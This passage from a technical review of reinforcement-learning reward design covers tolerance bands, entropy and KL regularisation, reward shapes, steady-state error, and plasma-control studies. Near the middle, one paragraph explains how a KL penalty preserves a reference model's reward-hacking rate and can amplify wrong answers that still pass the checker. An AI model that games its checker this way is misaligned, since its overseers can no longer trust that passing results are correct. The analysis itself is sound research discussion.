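The theorem assumes continuous rewards and a finite number of tied actions. A hard band on a continuous quantity breaks both assumptions, because the reward jumps at the edges and infinitely many outcomes tie. The best outcome in the running example can still switch, though. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple case where the reward is c times the position x, so the best direction is right when c is positive and left when c is negative. Within the band, even a tiny penalty for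 moving down makes +1 the best outcome, and even a tiny bonus for moving down makes −1 the best.

Noise turns this jump into a very steep slope. With s = 0.1, the best mean is 0.45 under a penalty of one millionth per unit and −0.45 under a bonus of the same size. Training would take a very long time to follow such small reward gradients, so in practice the point where the policy entered the band would probably matter more.

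A language model fits the theorem better, because it chooses from a finite vocabulary, which makes Xu's continuity assumption hold for any reward. But the proof only shows that some small change causes a switch, and most small changes might not. The theorem also describes exactly optimal policies, which training usually doesn't reach. Xu suggests that random variation in training could itself push a model between tied strategies, and leaves the combined effect to future work.

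In an experiment, Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to marked differences on safety and values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu appears to have trained only one model per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the differences. The experiment also doesn't establish that the original reward had ties.

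### Breaking ties with entropy or a reference policy

Designers can break ties between policies by adding an entropy bonus, weighted by α, that rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more actions. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value, so actions with equal values get equal probabilities.

Xu proves that this makes the policy change continuously with the reward. When the reward changes by at most Δ, the share of probability that moves between actions in any one situation is at most Δ / (2α(1 − γ)). With α = 0.1 and a reward change of 0.001, that limit is 0.5% for a one-step task (γ = 0). For a long task with γ = 0.99, it is 50%, which is a weak guarantee.

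The bonus also moves policies away from the edge, but a larger bonus puts more outcomes outside the band. Suppose the policy in the running example can choose any spread of outcomes, with no other noise, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of distance from +3 in either direction. With α = 0.01, its outcomes average 0.90 and almost never leave the band. With α = 0.1, they spread across the band, with 0.07% falling outside and the rest averaging about 0.31. With α = 1, the bonus outweighs the reward and 82% of outcomes fall outside.

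An entropy bonus may not be enough to keep a policy spread across equally rewarded regions. Sinha and colleagues tested several methods, all with entropy bonuses, on a grid with multiple such regions. A standard method that scores each attempt against others in its group still put most of its probability on one region. Their alternative divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. This cut the error against the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a two-dimensional grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 on a four-dimensional one.

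Language model training more often uses a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Dymetman shows that, as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with the failing answers removed and the passing ones kept in their original proportions. In his toy example, the reference model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. That limiting policy gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, whereas an entropy bonus would favour one third each.

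This result assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. One passes 93% of the time and stays close to the restricted model's proportions. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. From his figures, the second candidate scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. A weaker penalty can therefore favour a model that repeats a few reliable answers, even though the theoretical limit keeps the full variety.

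The effect of the penalty depends on the reference policy. In the running example, a reference policy that does nothing pulls outcomes back towards +3, so the penalty reinforces the movement cost. A reference policy that already holds the target pulls outcomes towards the middle. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training language models with automatic checkers, makes a similar point about wrong answers that pass. The penalty tends to preserve the reference model's ratio between two accepted answers, but equal rewards don't show that both are correct. The penalty also limits how far the rate of reward hacking can move from the reference model's rate, so it keeps hacking rare only if hacking was rare in the reference model. In Dymetman's example, if the answer that started at 0.22 were an empty pass, training towards the restricted model would double its probability to 0.44.

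## Choosing the shape of the reward around the target

A designer can stop a policy from settling at the edge of the band by making the reward increase towards the target inside the band. The increase has to be steep enough to outweigh the secondary penalty that pushes the policy away from the target. The shape of the reward outside the band determines whether a policy that starts far away has a slope to follow, and whether a policy that reaches the band stops at its edge or slightly beyond it.

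### Common shapes

In this table, x is the size of the error divided by δ, so the band edge is at x = 1.

| Shape | Formula | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 1.1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard band | 1 if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat top, Gaussian decay | 1 if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0.1^((x − 1)²) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Distance to the zone | −max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −1 |
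| Stepped bands | 1 up to x = 0.5, 0.5 up to 1, 0.25 up to 1.5, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partial credit | max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | exp(−x²) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Wide plus narrow Gaussian | 0.6 exp(−0.5x²) + 0.4 exp(−20x²) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Absolute error | −x | 0 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Squared error | −x² | 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −1.21 | −4 |

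The flat top with Gaussian decay is one setting of the `tolerance()` function in *dm_control* (Doron, Trochim and colleagues, 2020). ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* adapts this function for another robot simulator and, by default, gives a reward of 0.1 at one margin outside the band.

*Nested Mixture of Experts* uses a linear decay for some tasks, but a hard band around the target position for its simulated arm. The speed terms for its hopping and running robots have margins of 2 and 10, equal to the speeds at which those terms reach their maximum. Each speed term therefore starts to rise as soon as the robot moves forward from a standstill.

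In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) suggest the negative of the distance to a target zone as one possible reward for controlling chemical processes. This is the epsilon-insensitive loss with its sign reversed, and a designer can also square the distance. Bo and colleagues combine it with a lower, fixed reward when the process leaves the set of states where some controller could keep it indefinitely.

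For transit predictions, Fang and colleagues used the partial-credit reward max(0, 1 − x^α), where α is at least 1. The table shows α = 1. As α grows, the reward becomes flatter in the middle and steeper at the edge, approaching a hard band.

### How steep the inner slope must be

In the running example, δ = 1 and each unit of movement incurs a penalty of c = 0.1. If we ignore noise for now, a policy that stops slightly further from the target avoids a penalty of c per unit of distance but loses reward at a rate equal to the reward's slope. It therefore gains by moving closer where the slope is greater than c, and by stopping earlier where the slope is less than c.

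Suppose the reward inside the band is 1 − k|e|, which falls at a constant rate k on each side of the target. The policy then goes all the way to the target if k exceeds c and stops at the edge of the band if k is smaller. With c = 0.1, a slope of 0.11 brings the policy to the target, while a slope of 0.09 leaves it at the edge, where it would stop if the reward were flat.

With a quadratic reward, 1 − qe², the slope is 2qe, which shrinks to zero at the target. It equals c at

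e = c/(2q).

With q = 0.5, the policy stops at 0.1. Doubling q halves the offset, but no finite q removes it. If q is below c/(2δ), which is 0.05 here, the two slopes would balance only outside the band, so the policy stops at the edge.

The same reasoning gives a stopping point for every shape, with δ = 1 and c = 0.1:

| Shape | Where the policy stops |
|---|---|
| Squared distance to the zone | 1.05 |
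| Flat top, Gaussian decay | 1.02 |
| Hard band | 1 |
| Distance to the zone | 1 |
| Stepped bands | 0.5 |
| Partial credit, α = 4 | 0.29 |
| Partial credit, α = 2 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian | 0.05 |
| Squared error | 0.05 |
| Wide plus narrow Gaussian | 0.006 |
| Partial credit, α = 1 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0 |

Two of these shapes leave the policy outside the band. Their slope is zero at the edge, so a small step outside loses almost no reward but still reduces movement. With the squared distance, the policy settles c/(2q) outside the band. A designer who softens a hard band to make it easier to learn can therefore cause small, permanent violations.

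Some shapes that centre the policy well guide it poorly from a distance. At the resting point of +3, the Gaussian's slope is 0.0007 and the wide-plus-narrow Gaussian's is 0.02. Both are below c, so a policy that starts there lowers its score by moving a little towards the target. Absolute error has a slope of 1 at every distance, and squared error has a slope of 6 at +3.

Some bounded rewards still slope all the way to the target. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses one to shape the plasma in a fusion reactor. The reward for each measured distance is 1 only at zero, falls to 0.1 at 8 cm, and has a slope of about 0.18 per centimetre next to the target.

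Noise rounds off the sharp point of a linear reward, so even that leaves a small offset. If the outcomes scatter with standard deviation s, the best mean is

s × Φ⁻¹((1 + c/k)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the best mean is 0.07, compared with 0.73 for the flat band. The quadratic offset doesn't change, because the noise adds the same average penalty wherever the policy aims. Both results assume that the band edge is too far away to matter.

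These calculations use a secondary penalty with a constant slope, like the one on the summed size of actions in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. A squared effort penalty, ρu², has a slope of 2ρu, which depends on the effort u needed to hold the outcome in place. If holding the target takes no effort, c is zero there, so a quadratic reward leaves no offset.

### Comfort bands in buildings

In the heated house example, the comfort band runs from 20 to 26 °C and the heating penalty is 0.2 points per degree. With a linear preference for 23 °C, the policy holds 23 °C if the preference is worth more than 0.2 points per degree. With a quadratic preference of 0.1 points per squared degree, the policy holds 22 °C, which is 0.2/(2 × 0.1) = 1 degree below the target.

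Higher energy prices also affect the two shapes differently. Doubling the heating penalty to 0.4 points lowers the best temperature from 22 to 21 °C under the quadratic reward, but from 23 to 20 °C under a linear preference of 0.3 points per degree. The quadratic shape seems better for a designer who wants to give up comfort gradually as energy prices rise, and a steep linear one for a designer who wants a fixed temperature.

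A designer who only wants to keep the house away from the edge of the comfort band can penalise the temperature's distance from a narrower zone, 21 to 25 °C. If the penalty exceeds 0.2 points per degree, the policy settles at 21 °C, one degree inside the comfort band, and heats the house by two degrees less than it would to hold 23 °C.

Measured behaviour is harder to interpret than this arithmetic. The learned zone-temperature controller saved energy when its comfort bounds were relaxed, but it also had more comfort violations than the optimiser. Some of the saving may therefore have come from letting temperatures go outside the bounds rather than keeping them just inside.

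### Quadratic and absolute-value rewards

Trained controllers often settle slightly off target, an error engineers call steady-state error. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured this error in two driving simulations. In the first, a car had to correct a 5-metre error in its distance from a car ahead travelling at a constant speed. In the second, a car had to move 4 metres sideways to the centre of another lane.

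They trained policies with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Their quadratic reward penalised the squares of the position error, the control action, and the rate at which acceleration or steering changed. Their absolute-value reward penalised the magnitudes of the same quantities. For comparison, they also solved the same problems with a numerical optimiser.

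| Method and reward | Final error, car following | Final error, lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, quadratic | 0.00045 mm | 0.0024 mm |
| DDPG, quadratic | 270 mm | 23 mm |
| DDPG, absolute value | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |
| DDPG, quadratic plus late accumulated error | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| DDPG, quadratic plus gradually weighted accumulated error | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |

The 270 mm arose because DDPG did not reach the best policy, so c/(2q) does not explain it. The car ahead travels at a constant speed, so holding the right distance takes no acceleration and the action penalties vanish at the target. The optimiser used the same quadratic reward and ended almost exactly on target, which confirms this.

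The quadratic reward flattens near the target, which suggests why the policy stopped where it did. With the paper's weights, an error of 270 mm lowers the score by about 0.0001 points per time step under the quadratic reward and by 0.006 under the absolute-value one, 56 times as much. The DDPG policy's total score was −9.24, 1.3% worse than the optimiser's −9.12, so improving the final position would have raised the score very little. Wang and colleagues report one figure per reward and no spread across training runs, but the absolute-value reward gave a much smaller error in both tasks.

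The absolute-value reward also made the control jumpier, with large spikes in the rate at which acceleration and steering changed. The penalties on the actions may have caused this, rather than the penalty on the error. An absolute-value penalty is the same for one change of 2 units as for two changes of 1 unit, whereas a squared penalty is twice as large for the single change and so favours spreading it out. A reward with absolute error and squared action penalties might therefore produce control that is both accurate and smooth, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

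### Penalising or correcting accumulated error

Classical controllers often remove a steady-state error with an integral term, which adds up past errors and adjusts the controller's action in proportion to the sum. Even a small lasting error eventually produces a large correction. Wang and colleagues put a similar sum into the reward. They found that summing errors from the start made training very slow and sometimes stopped it from converging, because the large early errors dominated. One of their versions starts the sum only once the car should have settled, and the other gradually raises the weight on later errors.

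In the car-following task, the first version of the penalty starts summing the error at step 125 of 600. A constant error of 270 mm would add up to 128 metres by the last step, where the penalty would be about 0.46 points, compared with 0.0001 from the ordinary error term. The penalty cut the final error to 7.3 mm without causing large spikes, but the absolute-value reward was still more accurate.

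Wang and colleagues' policy doesn't observe the accumulated error, so it can't use that error to correct its actions as a classical controller would. The extra term only increases the penalty for lasting errors during training. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put the integral term in the controller instead. For each control input, their policy produces two numbers. One acts immediately, and the other goes into a running sum that the controller adds to the first. The policy can then build up a lasting correction without having to produce exactly the right value at every step.

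Weber and colleagues also penalise both numbers to teach the policy to use the sum for lasting corrections. This penalty fades to zero during training so that it doesn't pull the final outcome off target. In simulations of an electric motor and a power-grid inverter, their method cut the steady-state error by up to 52% compared with ordinary DDPG.

They attribute steady-state errors to imperfect policy networks and limited training time, and argue that reward design alone can't remove them. Wang and colleagues, however, cut the car-following error by 97% by changing only the reward. The two results are hard to compare because the inverter task had outside disturbances and the car-following task didn't. A policy that can't observe a disturbance may need the running sum to correct for it, whatever the reward.

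An integral term in the controller would not fix an offset of c/(2q), because the reward is highest at that offset and a well-trained policy would use the running sum to stay there. Where a good simulator exists, the designer can check whether the reward is at fault by running an optimiser on it. If the optimiser also stops short of the target, the designer needs to change the reward. If it reaches the target, the fault lies in the training or in what the policy can observe and represent.

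### Combining a wide and a narrow Gaussian

A wide Gaussian can guide a policy from far away but is almost flat near the target. A narrow one is steep near the target but gives no guidance from a distance. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, added the two together to train a small simulated drone to hover. Their basic reward for horizontal position is

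0.25 × (0.6 exp(−0.5d²) + 0.4 exp(−20d²)),

where d is the distance from the target in metres. Other terms reward the right height and orientation and a low speed, and penalise sudden changes in the motor commands.

A Gaussian behaves like a quadratic reward near its peak, so the inner-slope rule applies. Ignoring the common factor of 0.25, the sum of the wide and narrow Gaussians has q = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.3. A wide Gaussian alone, with the same peak height, has q = 0.5. Adding the narrow Gaussian makes the offset about 17 times smaller for a given small secondary penalty. For slow inspection flights, Lagos Suarez and colleagues used an even narrower peak, with 150 instead of 20.

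The narrow peak helps only if the drone can hold its position more precisely than the peak is wide. With position noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in one direction, the narrow term's average contribution to q falls from 8 to about 0.2. A designer therefore gains little from making the peak much narrower than the remaining noise.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues trained basic, fast and slow versions of the controller, with five random seeds for each. They tested each version in 100 simulated flights from random positions up to 2 metres away along each horizontal axis. Steady-state errors stayed within 2% of the target, or 2 cm for the target height of 1 metre. At least three quarters of the flights had no overshoot in position. The study didn't compare this reward with a single Gaussian or any other shape, so it shows the combination can work but not that it works better. They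 also warn that penalising changes in the motor commands too heavily can cause large steady-state errors.

### Evidence in favour of stepped rewards

A stepped reward worked better in one particle-accelerator study, although the argument so far favours rewards that slope all the way to the target. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) trained policies for a CERN accelerator that splits bunches of protons before they go on to the Large Hadron Collider. In one stage, the accelerator splits each bunch into three, which should be identical. One policy adjusts the timing (phase) of the electric fields that split the bunch, and another adjusts a voltage.

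A loss measures how much the resulting bunches differ, and thresholds divide it into bands. Each step outside the target band incurs a fixed penalty, smaller in bands nearer the target. Reaching the target band earns 100 points and ends the attempt. Wulff and Lasheen say this reward led to the optimum faster than comparable continuous rewards, but they give no figures for the comparison, so their claim is weak evidence about stepped rewards in general.

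The result is still plausible for this task. The attempt ends at the target, so the policy never has to hold a position inside a flat region. A single action can change a phase by up to 10 degrees, as much as the largest starting error in training, so the policy can easily cross from one band to another. The penalty on every step also favours reaching the target quickly.

Each policy reached the target in all 50 of its simulated tests, taking an average of 3.6 steps for the phase policy and 1.6 for the voltage policy. The policies earned no extra reward for going further into the target band, but that hardly mattered because the band was strict. Differences in bunch intensity stayed below 2.5%, while the acceptance limit for the final beam is 10%. In real use, a separate neural network had to make a rough first correction because the policies struggled with large phase errors.

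Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, studied how far apart the steps in such a reward need to be. They divide the possible states into tiers, from worst to best, and give every state in a tier the same reward. With discount factor γ, the rewards of neighbouring tiers must satisfy

rᵢ < rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ),

and no reward may be positive. The right-hand side is the total discounted reward for staying in the better tier forever. Spending one step in a tier must therefore be worse than spending forever in the next tier up. With γ = 0.95, the five best tiers could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1 and −842.1.

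For tasks with three tiers (goals, obstacles and everything else) where reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task, Zhou and colleagues prove that a reward with suitable gaps between the tiers gives a Pareto-optimal policy. This means that no other policy can improve on it at any point in time, either in reaching a goal or in avoiding obstacles, without doing worse on one of the two at some point. Ranking the tiers correctly isn't enough without suitable gaps. In a small grid world, they drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava, and 90.5% of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

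Tiered rewards also led to faster learning in several navigation tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared them with a fixed penalty per step and with a reward that added a bonus or penalty for moving between the same tiers. In one of the three tasks with image inputs, learning was slower at first with the tiered reward than with the reward for moving between tiers, but the tiered reward later overtook it. Neither alternative was a smooth function of distance, so these experiments don't test the CERN finding. They also involved reaching a goal, whereas a policy that has to stay near a target and incurs a secondary penalty could still settle at the edge of the top tier.

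Adding more tiers usually sped up learning. In an image-based task with four connected rooms, however, five tiers worked best, and performance fell with seven and fell further with nine. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way they rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0. The gaps between tiers grow so quickly that, after rescaling, the better tiers all had rewards within about a millionth of zero. The training algorithm could barely distinguish them, so the reward was effectively flat again close to the goal.

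## Setting the width of the band and tightening it during training

Narrowing the tolerance band rewards greater precision but makes the band harder to find, and a policy that starts far away may never find it. The table shows the effect of changing the half-width δ of the hard band in the running example, where the outcome starts at +3 and the noise is s = 0.5.

| δ | Outcomes in the band at the start | Gain in expected reward per unit, first small step | Best mean outcome | Outcomes in the band at the best mean |
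|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.108 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.0003 | 0.115 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 68% |

Only the widest band rewards the first small step enough to outweigh the penalty of 0.1 per unit, but a policy trained with that band settles almost a full unit from the target. The narrowest band is so tight compared with the noise that even the best policy misses it a third of the time.

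Training in two stages can avoid the trade-off. Suppose the policy trains with δ = 2 until it settles 0.98 from the target, and the designer then cuts δ to 1. About half of the policy's outcomes already land in the new band, and moving inwards raises the expected reward by about 0.8 per unit, so the policy keeps moving until it is 0.115 from the target.

The second stage fails if the policy has become too consistent by the time it starts. With s = 0.1, the best mean for the wide band is 1.73, more than seven standard deviations from the edge of the new band. Almost no outcomes land in the new band, so only the movement penalty still affects training, and it moves the policy back towards +3.

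### The thresholds in a plasma-control reward

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* compared wide and narrow rewards for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policies trained in a simulator, where they set the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second.

The reward came from an earlier TCV controller by Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They scored each error with a smooth function so that large errors would still give a learning signal early in training and the policy would still have a reason to become more precise later. Two thresholds, called good and bad, set the width. For an error d, the score is

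r = min(1, 2/(1 + 19^x)), with x = (d − good)/(bad − good).

The score is 1 for any error up to good, falls to 0.1 at bad, and approaches 0 beyond that. (The 2023 paper prints the formula with the two ends swapped, but its text describes this version.)

The baseline thresholds were 0.005 and 0.05, and the tighter ones were 0 and 0.025. The paper gives no units, but workshop slides by Felici (2022) list distance in metres for the reward term that measures the position of X-points, where the plasma boundary crosses itself. That makes the baseline thresholds for this term 0.5 cm and 5 cm. The term that measures the boundary's shape is probably also in metres, since it uses the same numbers.

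| Error | Score, baseline thresholds | Score, tighter thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The baseline reward is flat for errors up to 0.5 cm, while the tighter reward slopes all the way to the target. The tighter reward is steeper for errors below about 1.5 cm. Above that, the baseline is steeper, and at 10 cm its slope is more than 100 times as large.

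The researchers argue that, in theory, most thresholds should lead to much the same policy, because they all give smaller errors higher scores. In practice, training follows noisy gradients and cannot search every policy. The argument also fails for errors below 0.5 cm, where the baseline doesn't give smaller errors higher scores.

### Holding a shape the plasma already has

In the simpler task, the policy took over a plasma that already had roughly the right shape and had to keep it there. The researchers trained five policies with each reward. The figures below are averages with 95% confidence intervals. The shape error is the root-mean-square distance between the actual and target boundaries.

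| Reward | Shape error (cm) | Error in plasma current (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Tighter from the start | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Gradually tightened | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The tighter reward cut the shape error by 65%, and its interval doesn't overlap with the baseline's. The researchers think the tighter reward worked because the plasma started close to the goal, so the policy needed little exploration.

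If the shape thresholds are in metres, the baseline policies' flat region ends at 0.5 cm, close to their average error of 0.567 cm. That looks like edge settling, but the match is only approximate. The interval runs from 0.35 to 0.79 cm, and the reward uses a different formula from the reported average to combine the errors at 32 boundary points. Some of those points could have been well inside the edge and others well outside.

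The tighter reward also changed two thresholds at once. Moving the good threshold to 0 removed the flat region, and moving the bad threshold to 2.5 cm made the score fall faster, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Two more sets of runs would separate the two effects, one with thresholds of 0 and 5 cm and one with 0.5 and 2.5 cm.

In the runs with gradual tightening, good was 0 throughout, so the reward never had a flat region, while bad shrank from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over 6 million updates. For about the last 40% of training, the policies had exactly the reward that worked so well when used from the start. They still finished no significantly more accurate than the baseline, so removing the flat region was evidently not enough on its own.

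The researchers attribute this mainly to the value function, the network that predicts future reward and guides changes to the policy. As the reward tightened, the same plasma state earned different scores at different times, so the network's predictions kept going out of date. Stored experience also kept its old scores until newer experience replaced it. They also suggest that the policy was less able to adapt by the time the reward had become demanding, because its exploration noise usually shrinks during training. This is the same problem as in the running example with s = 0.1. The researchers didn't test either explanation separately.

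### Forming a shape the plasma doesn't have yet

The harder task was to create a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points close together. The policy had to form the X-points some distance apart and then move them closer together. This time the researchers changed the thresholds only for the X-point score.

They compared four training plans, again with five runs each. The second-stage and extra-training policies both continued from the baseline policy, so the only intended difference between them was the reward.

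| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Error in plasma current (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Baseline, then a tighter second stage | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Baseline, then extra training | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Tighter from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

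The second stage cut the X-point error by 57% from the baseline, but the baseline's interval is wide enough to include the new figure. The comparison with extra training is stronger because the two intervals are well apart. The tighter reward gave an error 47% lower than longer training with the unchanged reward.

The units are known for X-points, so the error after extra training can be compared with the reward's threshold. Further training with the baseline reward reduced the average error to 0.541 cm, just outside the 0.5 cm at which that reward stops improving. When the flat region was removed, the error fell well below 0.5 cm. This is consistent with a policy that stops improving where its reward does, although the steeper slope outside 0.5 cm could also have helped.

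Making X-points more precise may have made shape and current control less accurate. Shape and current errors were both slightly larger after the tighter second stage than after extra training. The differences weren't statistically significant, but a designer who cares about all three quantities would want to check for this trade-off.

When training used the tighter reward from the start, the policy typically failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. The researchers say the tighter reward left only a small region with any useful reward, so a misplaced X-point earned little and gave little indication of how to improve. The large spread in the results suggests that some runs found this region.

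The way *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* combines its scores probably made matters worse. The total reward is an average in which each component score x has a weight proportional to e^(αx). With a negative α, the lowest scores dominate, which discourages the policy from neglecting any one goal. The researchers point out that this can hide progress on the other goals. It can even penalise that progress. For example, with two equally important components and α = −5 (the value in several later plasma controllers), raising the shape score from 0.5 to 0.6 while the X-point score is 0 lowers the total from 0.038 to 0.028. A policy that hasn't found the X-point would lose reward by improving the shape, even though a better shape might help it find the X-point.

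The study tested gradual tightening only on the simpler task and a separate second stage only on the harder one, so it doesn't show directly that one abrupt change works better than many small ones. Timing plausibly mattered, because the gradual version changed the reward while the policy was still learning the basics, whereas the second stage began with a policy that could already do the task.

### What happened on the real machine

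The researchers then ran some of the policies on TCV itself. The table gives the errors in centimetres for individual policies, each run in one real discharge.

| Quantity and policy | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary shape, baseline reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Boundary shape, tighter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |
| X-points, earlier controller | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| X-points, reward adjusted for X-point accuracy | 0.27 | 1.74 |

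The tighter reward halved the boundary error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on the machine. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so this doesn't establish that the tighter reward is worse in reality. The researchers guess that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the limit of the range covered in training, and that the more precise policy handled this less well. If so, this is an example of the weakness described earlier, where a policy with a small margin degrades most when conditions change.

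The X-point result was better, with the error falling by 52% on these figures (59.7% according to the text). But some unknown part of that gain came from other improvements made to the training system after the older policy. The error was also measured only until the new policy lost control of the plasma, 0.58 seconds after taking over. The new policy's error on the machine was still six times its error in simulation, so tightening the reward further would probably have achieved little without a better simulator.

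### Widths in later plasma controllers

Three later controllers, all led by the company Next Step Fusion, use rewards with no fully flat region at the target. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) designed the 8 cm reward from the previous section for DIII-D, an American tokamak. It is wider than the TCV baseline in centimetres but similar relative to the size of the machine, because DIII-D's plasma ring has about twice the radius. Training started with the plasma near its target shape, and an attempt ended if the error exceeded 16 cm.

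On the real machine, one of these controllers kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases. An error of 1.2 cm scores 0.78, which leaves a clear incentive to improve. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the experiment, so narrowing the reward may not have been the most useful next step.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, kept the 8 cm threshold for a more varied task. Their policy had to move between 120 plasma shapes, with a new target every quarter of a second. To choose the shapes, they went through past experiments and added a shape whenever it differed from the last one added by more than 8 cm on average. A wide reward makes sense for such large jumps, because an 8 cm error scores 0.1 with their threshold but only 0.0002 with the tighter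 TCV thresholds.

Boundary errors on DIII-D were between 2.6 and 3.4 cm in three test conditions. In a separate simulator, the machine's conventional controller had smaller boundary errors than the learned policy in all three. Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that operating point, and that it can't work with missing sensors as the learned policy can. They didn't test whether a second training stage with a tighter band would have made the learned policy as accurate as the conventional controller.

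The widest reward is in Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*. Their policy works in a simulation of EAST, a tokamak in China, and has to grow a small plasma into a larger one with two X-points. Each component score is

r = 1/(1 + (d/γ)²),

where γ is the error that earns half marks. It is 30 cm for each X-point and 60 cm for the boundary. This score has no flat top, but its slope vanishes at the target, as with a quadratic reward.

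Those widths leave little incentive for precision. The policy's typical X-point error of 8 cm already scores 0.93, and halving it would add only 0.05. The boundary score varies even less in practice, because training ends an attempt once any of the main boundary points is more than 20 cm from its target, and an error of 20 cm still scores 0.9. This cutoff therefore acts as a hard outer band, and probably does more than the score to keep the boundary near its target.

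The policy receives a separate bonus of 1 point per step for reaching the stage with X-points. Around that transition, almost all of the policies that Adishchev and colleagues trained stretched the plasma much faster than their targets specified. The researchers suggest that this makes the transition smoother and more stable. Whether or not it does, the reward would encourage the behaviour, because the bonus is worth far more than the small loss of tracking score. The researchers had designed the reward to allow such a short deviation.

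In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed the X-points in 86% of cases and kept them to the end in 58%. Adishchev and colleagues consider it accurate enough for planning experiments but not for running a real machine, and suggest improving it with longer training and "more aggressive margins". None of the three studies compared different widths, so they are better evidence of which widths designers choose than of which work best.

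### Tightening when the policy is ready

A schedule based on the number of updates tightens the reward whether or not the policy has kept up. Researchers who train robots to handle objects sometimes use performance as the trigger instead, and shrink the distance that counts as success once the policy succeeds often enough. (Shrinking length limits for language models raise a similar question of pace.)

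The running example shows roughly how large each step can be. With s = 0.1, the policy settles 0.27 inside the edge of the band. If the designer moves the edge inwards by less than twice that margin, or 0.54, the policy still gains more from following the edge than it loses to the movement penalty. So it can get from δ = 2 to δ = 1 in two steps of 0.5, but not in one step of 1. Right after the first step, only about 1% of its outcomes land in the new band, which is enough in principle but could take many samples to learn from.

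A performance trigger can also get stuck. Suppose the designer tightens the band whenever 80% of outcomes land inside it. A policy centred on the target can't reach 80% once the half-width is below about 1.3 standard deviations of its noise, so tightening stops there. That may be sensible if the noise will remain after training. If it is exploration noise that the designer will switch off after training, the trigger should depend on test runs without it.

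A performance trigger does not solve the problem of out-of-date predictions either, because every change still alters the score of the same behaviour. If small changes are frequent, the value function may never catch up.

### A procedure for choosing the width

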